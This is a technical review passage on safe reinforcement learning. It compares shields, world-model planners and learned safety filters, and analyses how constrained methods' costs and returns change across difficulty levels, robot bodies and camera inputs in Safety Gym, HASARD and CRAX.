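Engineers can calculate an exact shield if they know which states can follow which, even without the probabilities. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, measured how long this takes in grid worlds where the agent cannot see its exact position. The shield has to work with the set of states the agent might be in. With $n$ states there are $2^n - 1$ such sets, or about 137 billion for 37 states, although many never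 occur.

Carr and colleagues also split each problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and calculated a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every partial shield allows it. In Obstacle, a maze with traps, the times were:

| Grid width | States | One shield | Split shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| 8 | 65 | 18 s | 5 s |
| 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
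| 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |

As the grid grew from width 6 to width 16, the number of states grew sevenfold and the time to compute a single shield grew more than six-thousandfold. Each extra moving object multiplies the number of states, because each position of the agent can occur with each position of the object. In Intercept, where the agent has to catch another robot, a grid of width 10 has 9,690 states instead of 101. At width 16 it has 49,235, and only the split shield finished, in 4,601 seconds.

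Carr and colleagues report that agents with split shields also reached higher reward than unshielded ones. This is unsurprising in Obstacle, where an agent that enters a trap loses 1,000 points and can never leave.

Robots with continuous states have a similar problem. Standard methods calculate the safe set on a grid of state values. With ten values per variable, six variables give a million combinations, and the 17 variables of a simple simulated walker give $10^{17}$. According to Oh and colleagues, exact calculation is impractical beyond six continuous variables. Their two car tasks have 40 and 72 observation variables, so they had to train a neural network to approximate the safe set.

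### One decision in a world model

A world model can plan around harm without calculating a safe set. In *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), the model compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and the cost. The planning version of the method then makes each decision as follows:

1. It samples about 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long.
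2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
3. If enough sequences meet the cost budget, the planner keeps those with the highest predicted return. If too few do, it keeps those with the lowest cost.
4. It samples new sequences close to the ones it kept, and repeats the process six times in total.
5. The agent takes the first action of a sequence from the final round, then plans again.

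The planner divides a short plan's cost by 15 and multiplies it by the episode length to compare it with the budget for a whole episode. With 1,000-step episodes, one predicted unsafe step counts as a cost of about 67, above the budget of 2 that Huang and colleagues used. They avoided a budget of zero because the model predicts slightly positive costs even in safe places, so no plan would meet a budget of zero.

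Planning only fifteen steps ahead may miss some dangers. Other versions of SafeDreamer add a learned estimate of later costs and a Lagrange multiplier. One of them trains a policy inside the world model and acts without planning. It learned a quick way to push a box that the planning versions had difficulty finding, but planning earned more reward among moving obstacles.

On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera input, this policy-training version had 94.3% less cost than LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, at similar reward. Huang and colleagues also compared it with DreamerV3, a world-model learner trained on reward alone, on two racing tasks:

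| Task | SafeDreamer return | DreamerV3 return | SafeDreamer cost | DreamerV3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 763.1 | 775.1 | 0.04 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne, Level 1 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 0.43 | 56.4 |

SafeDreamer's return, normalised against the unconstrained baseline DreamerV3, was 98% on Car-Racing, where skidding counts as a cost, and 79% on FormulaOne, where the car has to avoid barriers and fences. In MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests with an average cost of 2.2. PPO with a penalty in its reward arrived 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1. Training and testing used the same road, with other cars in new positions, so these tests don't show how SafeDreamer would drive on other roads.

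An agent with a world model still needs experience. SafeDreamer collects its first data with a random policy in the real environment, and its model can predict a hazard only after learning from data about it. The advantage of the model is that the agent can reuse each unsafe step many times in simulation.

### Shielding Atari games

Video games have far too many states for an exact shield. An earlier method searched the emulator for a safe path up to five steps ahead, but with 18 joystick actions there are 1.9 million five-step paths. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) builds its shield on DreamerV3's world model instead. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), which describes an earlier version, calls the shield approximate because it uses learned dynamics and estimates violations from random samples.

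At each step, the shield samples 512 possible futures. Each starts with the proposed action and follows the task policy for 15 steps, and learned cost estimates extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to reduce cost, chooses the action. The shield blocks some actions that a perfect filter would allow, because the sampled futures always follow the task policy and never include the agent braking.

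The 99% threshold is meant to keep the true chance of a violation in the next 30 steps below 10%, with 9 points left for error. The number of samples $m$ needed to keep the error within $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, is

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With 512 samples and $\epsilon = 0.09$, $\delta$ is about 0.25, so the guarantee fails up to a quarter of the time. It also requires the world model's probabilities for the next state to be within 0.003 of the true ones everywhere. In practice, the case for the shield has to come from the results, which cover 10 million steps per game with a single seed:

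| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 | Violations, shielded | Best score, DreamerV3 | Best score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell in every game, by between 21% and 97%, and the best score stayed about the same or rose. Goodall and Belardinelli think the scores didn't fall because safety and reward are aligned in these games, and warn that this may not be true elsewhere. A best score comes from a single lucky episode, so the thirtyfold rise in Seaquest should be checked with more seeds before anyone relies on it. In Enduro, a racing game, an ordinary learner with no shield, Rainbow, had only 108,000 violations and a slightly higher best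 score.

### Filters built on learned models

Two methods from April 2026 use a learned model to build a filter for simulated robots. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t) - \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \ge 0$$

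Suppose the speed limit is 3 m/s, the robot runs at 2.5 m/s, $h$ is the remaining 0.5 m/s, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the robot can use at most a fifth of its margin in one step, so its next speed can be at most 2.6 m/s. If the model's prediction could be off by 0.05 m/s, the filter should keep the predicted speed at or below 2.55 m/s. When no action satisfies the rule, $\epsilon$ relaxes it at a heavy penalty in the calculation, so the filter cannot guarantee zero violations.

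Narava and colleagues trained the model on 1 million recorded steps, then trained the robot for another 1 million on three Safety-Gymnasium speed-limit tasks. They compared CAPSULE with FOCOPS and two Lagrangian methods, all with a budget of zero, using five seeds. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on Hopper and reduced them substantially on Walker and HalfCheetah, with returns comparable to the baselines overall. TRPO-Lagrangian had higher returns on Hopper and Walker but exceeded the speed limit much more often. The paper reports these results only as curves, from evaluation episodes run after each update. The curves show that the policies were safer at each stage of training, but don't include violations during the training episodes themselves.

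Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, do count them. Dyna-SAuR models the environment with seven networks that predict the next state, and treats the model as unreliable where they disagree. The safety filter learns entirely inside this model, where entering an unreliable region counts as a failure, just as falling over does. Dyna-SAuR keeps the filter fixed while the task policy learns, then retrains both from scratch in the next round. As new data make the model reliable in more regions, the next filter can allow more actions.

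For each state, the filter sets a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, an action is a force on the cart between −1 (left) and 1 (right). If the pole is tipping to the right, the filter might allow only forces of at least 0.2. It would then change a proposed force of −0.5 to 0.2 and leave a force of 0.6 unchanged.

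Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on a CartPole task with a goal near the end of the track, and on Walker, a two-legged robot that must keep its height and tilt within limits. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods in the comparison, and at most one failure per seed on CartPole. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on CartPole and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker. A similar model-based learner without a filter got a higher return on both tasks, so the filter or the slow expansion of the reliable region probably still reduces return.

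The move from CartPole to Walker shows how the method scales:

| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 17 |
| Action variables | 1 | 6 |
| Initial steps without safety constraints | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Time to train one filter | 40 minutes | 7 hours |

The failure count excludes the initial steps, so the total number of failures on Walker could be much higher than reported. The comparison is still fair because the other methods either used the same data or got an equal number of uncounted steps. Walker needs 4 million initial steps because the filter needs data on the effects of actions across a large part of a six-dimensional action space in every state it covers. Logged data from an existing controller could replace these steps if enough is available.

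More data did not solve exploration either. On CartPole, the reliable region expanded until the cart could reach a goal far outside the initial data, and return also rose. On Walker, the region expanded less and return stagnated. Eisele and colleagues list exploration in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation of the method.

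## Violations and return as hazards and task demands increase

Researchers usually test a method in a harder environment by training it again at a higher difficulty level of the same task. Safety Gym, HASARD and CRAX all have results by level. In all three, methods that steer cost towards a budget mostly kept it near or below that budget as the tasks got harder, but their return fell. It is harder to tell how much of that drop comes from the constraint, because a higher level often changes several things at once.

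### What the levels change

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues define the levels by the density of unsafe elements. Level 0 has none, Level 1 has some and Level 2 has many. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot simply memorise a safe path. Safety-Gymnasium took over these tasks, and the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* and Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* lists the settings:

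| | Goal, Level 1 | Goal, Level 2 | Push, Level 1 | Push, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area for robot and objects | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 |
| Hazards (danger zones on the floor) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Other obstacles | 1 vase, no cost | 10 vases, with cost | 1 pillar, no cost | 4 pillars, with cost |
| Objects with a cost, per unit of area | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

In Goal, the density of danger zones falls from 0.89 per unit of area at Level 1 to 0.63 at Level 2. The overall density of obstacles still rises because Level 2 adds nine vases and assigns a cost to touching them. If a robot has more unsafe steps at Level 2, the cause could be the longer trips, the extra obstacles or the new cost for touching vases.

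CRAX has a simpler design. Tomilin and colleagues vary one dominant setting in each task:

| Task | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Circle | Distance to boundary; hazards | 1.125; 0 | 1.05; 1 | 0.975; 2 |
| Push | Speed of the goal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reach | Hazards | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Pathway | Largest gap between hazards | 6 m | 4 m | 2 m |
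| Height | Height limit | 1.30 m | 1.15 m | 1.00 m |
| Lift | Feet to keep off the ground | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Velocity | Speed limit, relative to an unconstrained runner | 100% | 75% | 50% |

In six of the tasks, a difference between levels has one likely cause, but Goal and Circle change more than one thing at a time. Goal also shrinks the targets and adds solid obstacles, while Circle adds hazards as the boundary closes in.

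Levels change the most in HASARD, where Tomilin and colleagues add new mechanics as well as adjusting existing settings. In Volcanic Venture, the agent jumps between platforms above lava. The platforms are still at Level 1, change location at intervals at Level 2, and also move up and down at Level 3. Lava coverage rises from 60% to 80% over the same levels.

Collateral Damage adds no new mechanics at higher levels, but it changes five settings at once. The agent stands still and fires rockets at moving targets, with neutral creatures nearby. Between Level 1 and Level 3, the number of targets falls from four to two and their speed doubles. The number of neutral creatures rises from four to six, and each has a third of the health it had at Level 1. Everything is also almost twice as far away. Faster and more distant targets would reduce return even for an agent that ignores safety, while weaker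 and more numerous bystanders would raise cost. Because all five settings change across only three levels, the effect of each one can't be determined from the results. Measuring these effects would require extra runs that change one setting at a time from its Level 1 value to its Level 3 value.

### Map size on its own

No published study seems to have changed only the size of the map and measured return and cost under a fixed budget. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes close, with a map generator that sets grid size and the share of holes separately, but it uses the generator to choose a single map, a 12-by-12 grid with holes in 20% of its cells. It notes only informally that agents need more training episodes on larger maps. Carr and colleagues compared several grid widths in their shield experiments, but mainly to measure how long a shield takes to compute.

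Environments can also get harder because the obstacles grow, rather than the map. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its cost limit with training-sized obstacles and still have no guaranteed margin around larger ones. This is a warning about constrained methods rather than a finding, because the study did not test them.

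Anyone who runs the missing experiment has to decide whether to hold the number of hazards or their density fixed. Suppose Goal at Level 1, which has 8 hazards in a 3 × 3 area, is enlarged to 4 × 4. With the same 8 hazards, the density falls by 44%, so the larger map is safer. With 14 hazards, the density stays about the same, but the average trip grows from 1.6 to 2.1 units, because two random points in a square are on average about 0.52 side lengths apart. At the same speed, the robot reaches about a quarter fewer goals in 1,000 steps and collects fewer goal bonuses, whether or not it avoids hazards.

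Cost per step should change little in that second version. If the constrained methods still lost more return than the unconstrained baseline, map size would be a good explanation. Safety Gym's environment builder lets users set the placement area for each kind of object, so the experiment would be easy to set up.

### Why raw returns mislead

Returns from different levels are often on different scales. In HASARD's Precipice Plunge, unconstrained PPO had a return of 243 at Level 1, 325 at Level 2 and 487 at Level 3. The agent earns reward for every unit it descends into a cave, and PPO had further to descend at higher levels because the drop from one row of ledges to the next grows from 24 to 192 units. In Detonator's Dilemma, a human player's return rose from 31.5 to 37.1 between Level 1 and Level 3, while the number of barrels to blow up doubled.

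Dividing by unconstrained PPO's return at the same level removes most of this effect, provided that PPO learns each level about equally well. CRAX's Velocity task can be used to check this, because only the speed limit changes between levels. PPO ignores the limit, so its return should stay about the same. On Humanoid Velocity, its return was 5,376 at Level 1, 5,966 at Level 2 and 2,583 at Level 3. The drop at Level 3 probably comes from failed or unlucky runs, and it makes every constrained method's normalised return at that level too high.

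CRAX's Reach task passes the same check. PPO's return barely changed between levels, so the raw returns are directly comparable. The task is also the nearest thing to a test of hazard density alone:

| Hazards | PPO | PPOLag | CRPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 205.9 | 100.2 | 109.9 | 149.4 |
| 7 | 203.6 | 66.6 | 186.9 | 177.5 |
| 10 | 206.2 | 18.5 | 140.0 | 125.4 |

The three constrained methods had costs between 21.3 and 25.0 throughout. PPOLag lost four fifths of its return as the hazards increased from 4 to 10, but CRPO and FOCOPS both had higher returns with 7 hazards than with 4. Extra hazards should not raise the best return available within the budget, so a safe return of at least 187 was probably possible with 4 hazards, and all three methods scored well below that. PPO's cost was also slightly lower with 7 hazards (74.1) than with 4 (84.8). Much of the variation in this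 table therefore seems to reflect how well training went rather than how dangerous the task was.

### Safety Gym in 2019

The first large comparison by level is the one that Ray and colleagues published with Safety Gym. Averaged over the nine environments at each level, the normalised scores were:

| Method | Return, Level 1 | Return, Level 2 | Violation, Level 1 | Violation, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
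| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.354 | 0.126 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.509 | 0.153 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| CPO | 0.946 | 0.621 | 0.757 | 0.428 |

PPO-Lagrangian lost 64% of its normalised return between the levels and TRPO-Lagrangian lost 70%. CPO lost only 34%, but it was far over budget at both levels. (A third of the environments use a four-legged robot with which the Lagrangian methods earned almost nothing, and this lowers their averages.)

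Every method has a lower violation score in the harder environments, but this is partly an effect of the normalisation and does not necessarily mean that the methods became safer. The scores are divided by PPO's own excess over the budget, and PPO's cost jumped at Level 2. Suppose that the budget is 25 and PPO's cost is 65 at Level 1 and 200 at Level 2, giving excesses of 40 and 175. PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.034 at Level 1 then corresponds to an overshoot of 1.4, and its score of 0.019 at Level 2 to an overshoot of 3.3. Its overshoot more than doubles even though its score falls by almost half. In a single environment, its overshoot would have fallen only if PPO's excess grew by a factor of less than 1.8.

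The normalised cost rate has the same weakness. PPO-Lagrangian's rate fell from 0.299 to 0.190, but a method with the same cost at both levels would also have improved on this measure because PPO's cost rose. Raw cost alongside the budget is more useful for comparing violations between levels, since the budget stays at 25.

The Lagrangian methods seem to have stayed close to the budget on average at both levels, and their return relative to PPO seems to have fallen by about two thirds. The scores don't show whether a better method could have kept more of that return, because Safety Gym has no human player or known best safe policy to compare with.

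### Collateral Damage

HASARD does have a human player for comparison. In Collateral Damage, the return is the number of targets destroyed and the cost is the number of neutral creatures killed. The published results imply a budget of 5. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with five seeds:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO return | 78.6 | 53.6 | 34.9 |
| PPO cost | 41.1 | 61.1 | 84.4 |
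| PPOPID return | 43.3 | 27.2 | 14.5 |
| PPOPID cost | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| PPOPID return divided by PPO return | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Human return | 42.3 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Human cost | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

PPOPID kept its cost near 5 at every level, while PPO's cost doubled. PPOPID's return fell by two thirds, but most of that drop has little to do with the constraint, because PPO's return also fell by more than half. If PPOPID had still achieved 55% of PPO's return at Level 3, it would have scored 19.2. It scored 14.5, so its decline relative to PPO accounts for about 5 points of its 29-point drop.

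The gap grows because more neutral creatures die for each target destroyed. PPO destroyed 1.9 targets per neutral creature killed at Level 1, but only 0.4 at Level 3. PPOPID's ratio was much higher but also fell, from 8.6 to 2.9. With a budget of 5 neutral creatures killed per episode, a lower ratio means fewer targets destroyed. The human player's ratio fell similarly, from 10.3 to 3.3, which suggests that PPOPID's return on this task fell mostly because the task got harder, not because PPOPID failed to learn it.

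The other methods did not all follow this pattern. On this task, PPOLag kept between 35% and 37% of PPO's return at every level, with a cost slightly over the limit. PPOSauté's share fell from 33% to 8%. At Level 2 it still had the highest return of the methods strictly within the limit, 6.4 at a cost of 3.2, because PPOPID's cost of 5.12 was just over.

PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, changed the most. Its return fell from 87% of PPO's at Level 1 to 11% at Level 3, and its cost fell from 24.0 to 1.4. The fixed weight explains this well. With one point for each target and minus one for each neutral creature, PPO's shooting scores 37.5 at Level 1 but −49.6 at Level 3, so PPOCost learns to hold its fire at Level 3. The same weight left cost at almost five times the budget at Level 1 and about a quarter of it at Level 3.

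### When the constrained agent beats PPO

In Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone. It earns reward only on delivery, and heavier weapons earn more. Carrying more than its capacity incurs a cost and also slows it down:

$$v = \max\left(0.1\,v_0,\; v_0 - \frac{w - c}{c}\,v_0\right)$$

This applies when the load $w$ is above the capacity $c$, and $v_0$ is the normal speed. An agent that carries one and a half times its capacity moves at half speed. (The formula stops the slowdown at 10% of normal speed, although the HASARD paper's text gives 25%.)

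| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO return | 9.7 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| PPO cost | 109.3 | 99.6 | 118.2 |
| PPOPID return | 9.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| PPOPID cost | 49.8 | 50.3 | 33.9 |
| PPOPID return divided by PPO return | 0.93 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Human return | 18.6 | 16.9 | 9.0 |

PPOPID's return was higher than PPO's at Levels 2 and 3, probably because overloading, the unsafe behaviour on this task, also makes deliveries harder. At Level 1 the ground is almost flat, and a slow agent can still make its deliveries. Level 2 adds obstacles and raised ground that the agent has to jump onto. Level 3 adds decoys, which weigh as much as weapons but earn nothing, and 20 acid pits. An agent can jump over a pit, but perhaps not with a heavy load. Overloading therefore hinders the agent more at each level.

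PPO should in principle learn to carry less, because a lighter load would increase its return. But the reward arrives long after the agent picks up the weapon that slows it down. PPOPID gets a much earlier signal of the mistake, because it receives a cost as soon as it is overloaded.

A variant of the task supports this explanation. In HASARD's zero-budget version of Level 1, overloading immediately makes the agent drop its weapons. Because the consequence was immediate, PPO learned to avoid the heavier weapons without any cost signal, and its return was 14.0 instead of 9.7.

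PPO is therefore a poor upper bound on this task. The normalised return of PPOPID rises from 0.93 to 1.40, as if it coped better with harder levels, while its actual return falls by 69%. The human player delivered about twice as much as PPOPID at Level 1 and three times as much at Levels 2 and 3, at a lower cost each time. On five of HASARD's six tasks, PPOPID's return as a share of the human's was:

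| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 48% | 33% | 31% |
| Collateral Damage | 102% | 157% | 88% |
| Remedy Rush | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| Precipice Plunge | 95% | 72% | 52% |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 84% | 60% | 55% |

PPOPID never exceeded the cost budget by more than about 5% on these tasks, but its share of the human score was lower at Level 3 than at Level 1 on all five. The comparison is rough because the human scores are averages over only ten episodes and the human had Doom's full controls, while PPOPID had a simplified set. It still shows that much more return was available within the budget on most of the hard levels.

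Tomilin and colleagues attribute much of the human's lead over the agents at higher levels to strategy, since the agents act more precisely and react faster than the human. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and the lights periodically go out, the human fetched night-vision goggles. In Detonator's Dilemma, the human could push barrels away from bystanders before blowing them up. In Armament Burden, the human dropped heavy weapons far from the delivery zone. None of the tested methods reliably learned any of these strategies. Each strategy takes time early on and helps only later, and PPO had the same difficulty with heavy loads.

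### Fixed and adaptive penalties in CRAX

CRAX has the clearest contrast between a penalty that adapts to the budget and one that does not. The table gives each method's Safe% and its normalised return, averaged over the eight tasks:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag, tasks within budget | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPOLag, normalised return | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| PPOCost, tasks within budget | 88% | 38% | 25% |
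| PPOCost, normalised return | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

PPOLag and PPOCost looked almost the same at Level 1, so tests at that level alone would have given no reason to prefer either one. At the higher levels, PPOLag stayed safe but lost most of its return, while PPOCost kept its return but became unsafe.

PPOLag's improvement from 88% to 100% means little, since its only failure at Level 1 was a cost of 25.3 on Point Circle. PPOCost's decline is real, although its Level 1 result is inflated by tasks on which PPO also met the limit. Among the tasks where PPO exceeded the limit, PPOCost met it on five of six at Level 1, two of seven at Level 2 and two of eight at Level 3.

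With the same penalty weight of 1, PPOCost became too cautious on Collateral Damage and too reckless on most CRAX tasks. A fixed penalty can therefore lead to either problem when the environment gets harder, and the designer can't predict which one from a good result at one level.

For most other constrained methods, the share of safe tasks did not fall steadily with difficulty. FOCOPS's share rose from 75% to 88% and stayed there, and P3O's rose from 62% to 75%. CRPO's share fell from 75% to 62% to 38%, but four of its five failures at Level 3 were within 4% of the budget. PPOSauté's share fell from 38% to 12%, and its violations were large.

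Part of PPOLag's loss of return in Point Circle was unavoidable. The robot earns the most by orbiting at a set distance from the centre, and at Level 3 that orbit lies outside the boundary. Any policy that stays inside must give up some return, and the loss grows as the boundary closes in. PPOLag kept 71%, 51% and 42% of PPO's return at the three levels. CRPO kept 90%, 70% and 53%, with costs between 24.4 and 25.3, so PPOLag gave up more return than the cost budget required.

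### Point Push

Point Push is a cleaner test because Tomilin and colleagues list only one change between levels, the speed of the goal. The robot has to push a block into the goal while avoiding hazard zones. When the goal moves, the robot has to judge where the goal will be when the block arrives.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO return | 64.5 | 54.6 | 49.5 |
| PPO cost | 227.7 | 368.1 | 461.3 |
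| FOCOPS return | 64.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| FOCOPS cost | 24.4 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| PPOLag return | 26.6 | 10.9 | 5.8 |
| PPOLag cost | 17.6 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| PPOCost return | 26.9 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| PPOCost cost | 150.8 | 333.0 | 418.0 |

PPO's cost doubled although the table of level settings lists no additional hazards. The robot probably crosses more hazard zones when it has to chase the goal. A harder task can therefore raise violations even when the surroundings are no more dangerous, and counting hazards would not reveal this.

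At Level 3, FOCOPS achieved 82% of PPO's return with about 5% of its cost. PPOLag also stayed within the cost budget but achieved only 12% of PPO's return. Since FOCOPS achieved a return of 40.8 within the same budget, the safety constraint can't explain PPOLag's return of 5.8. The low return must come from how PPOLag learns, which tuning can change substantially. Differences between seeds could hardly explain a sevenfold gap over ten runs.

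At Level 3, PPOCost earned about the same return as FOCOPS but incurred 17 times the cost. Its return minus cost was −378.5, which is odd because a robot that stood still outside the hazard zones would score about 0. Either training got stuck in a bad policy, or the penalty used in training is on a different scale from the published cost. PPOCost's poor safety record in CRAX may therefore be due partly to the implementation as well as to the fixed weight.

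FOCOPS does not have a general advantage on hard levels. At Level 3 of CRAX's four walking and running tasks, it earned at most 10% of PPO's return, while PPOLag earned between 19% and 51% on three of them.

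## Violations and return with complex bodies, camera images and other domains

A task can be hard even with few hazards. A walking robot has to keep its balance before it can go anywhere, and a robot that sees through a camera must first locate the hazards. In a factory, one badly timed batch can make the rest of the schedule impossible. Researchers have tested these complications much less than extra hazards. In most of the tests, constrained methods lost a lot of return, and on some industrial problems they also exceeded the constraint budget.

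### Doggo in 2019

Safety Gym has three robots. Point and Car have two controls each, while Doggo has four legs with three controls per leg. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random movements would usually keep it upright and carry it some distance, but it still has to learn to walk. They trained it for 100 million steps, ten times as long as the other two. The scores below are averages over six environments per robot, normalised against PPO:

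| | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, return | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, violation | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, return | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, violation | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with Doggo and earned high returns, so the body alone was not too difficult. Both Lagrangian methods earned at least a third of PPO's return with Point and Car, so the hazards alone were not too difficult either. The Lagrangian methods failed with Doggo, where the robot had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. This failure is not visible in the violation scores, which are about as low for Doggo as for the other robots.

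Ray and colleagues conclude that constrained methods struggle to learn safe locomotion, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that an untrained Doggo stumbles into hazards, which raises the multiplier until standing still scores best. Doggo then gets no practice at walking. Point needs little practice to steer, so it is less likely to get stuck this way.

### Legged robots in CRAX

By 2026, constrained methods could make a simulated humanoid with 17 controls run within a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues report these results for Humanoid Velocity, where the limit at Level 3 is half of the limit at Level 1:

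| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO return | 5,376 | 5,966 | 2,583 |
| PPO cost | 1,153 | 1,245 | 607 |
| PPOLag return | 2,443 | 1,594 | 844 |
| PPOLag cost | 12.0 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| CRPO return | 2,824 | 2,953 | 2,846 |
| CRPO cost | 29.0 | 30.0 | 36.3 |

At Level 1, PPOLag earned 45% of PPO's return at about half the permitted cost, far better than the zero return with Doggo. The improvement is unlikely to come from better methods, because PPOLag is essentially PPO-Lagrangian from 2019. It trained for five times as many steps as Doggo, and the humanoid only has to run forward and limit its speed. CRAX also lets legged robots attempt Goal, Circle and Push, but the published results for those tasks use only the Point robot, so they don't show whether a walking robot can now navigate among hazards.

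Another CRAX experiment suggests that safe running by itself is fairly easy. To check their simulator, Tomilin and colleagues trained the four-legged Ant with PPO-Lagrangian under the same speed limit in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. In both, the return reached about 3,000 and the cost settled around the budget of 25 within 2 million steps, a fiftieth of Doggo's training. The speed limit was mild and Ant's body differs from Doggo's, but the result makes it more likely that Doggo failed because it had to steer around hazards while learning to walk.

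PPOLag's return on Humanoid Velocity fell by 65% between Levels 1 and 3. The tighter speed limit probably explains only part of that drop, since CRPO's return hardly changed. CRPO's Level 3 cost was 36.3, so if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the humanoid exceeded the limit on less than 2% of the steps in a full episode. A slightly slower run would probably meet the cost budget and still earn far more than PPOLag's Level 3 return of 844.

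Humanoid Height, where the robot must crouch while moving forward, also leaves room for higher returns. PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO had costs between 4.5 and 7.7 at every level, less than a third of the budget. At Levels 2 and 3, where PPO was over budget, these algorithms earned 10% to 71% of PPO's return. The choice of learner also matters a lot on this task. In a separate Level 1 comparison, a Lagrangian version of SAC earned a return of 4,988 within the budget, while PPOLag earned 2,719.

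The closest parallel to Doggo in CRAX is the six-legged robot in Spider Lift:

| Feet to keep off the ground | PPO return | PPO cost | PPOLag return | PPOLag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8 | 59.5 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 59.1 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 135.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

With four restricted feet, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO also had returns of at most 0.1 and costs below 2, so all four count as safe. The spider probably fell almost immediately. Standing on all six feet adds cost at every step, but a fall ends the episode and, in Lift, unlike in Walker Pathway, adds no cost. A six-legged robot of this design may also be unable to walk on two legs within the budget, in which case a return near zero may be close to the best possible.

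Training an agent to walk before introducing the constraint can help, but not on every task. On Walker Pathway at Level 3, Tomilin and colleagues started the constrained methods from a policy already trained with PPO. This worked better than training from scratch, which produced overly cautious walkers that left much of the budget unused. The same approach did not help on Humanoid Height.

### Camera images

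CRAX robots normally receive a list of numbers. For Point, these include distance readings for nearby objects and the direction of the goal. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on a single 64 by 64 pixel colour image from a camera either on the robot or outside it. They used Level 1 of each task and ten seeds.

No method learned a useful policy from images on the robot arm task or any of the walking and running tasks, which make up five of the eight tasks. A still image doesn't show how fast a joint is moving, and a camera on the robot may not show its legs. Because unconstrained PPO also failed on these five tasks, they can't be used to measure how much safety constraints reduce return. A constrained agent could even meet the safety limit without learning anything.

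On Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, every method earned a lower return from first-person images than from numeric observations, and a still lower return from the outside camera. No method learned to push the block using the outside camera. With images, the methods also had more trouble keeping cost within the budget, especially with the outside camera, and their results varied more between seeds. Tomilin and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the size of each drop in return is hard to state.

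They don't explain the losses, but missing information can reduce return and raise cost at the same time. Suppose that a robot makes 100 crossings per episode and that a hazard lies in the way on half of them. Going straight earns 1 point, with a cost of 1 if there is a hazard. A detour earns half a point and is always safe. The best average returns are:

| | Budget of 0 | Budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
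| Robot can see the hazards | 75 | 87.5 |
| Robot cannot see them | 50 | 75 |

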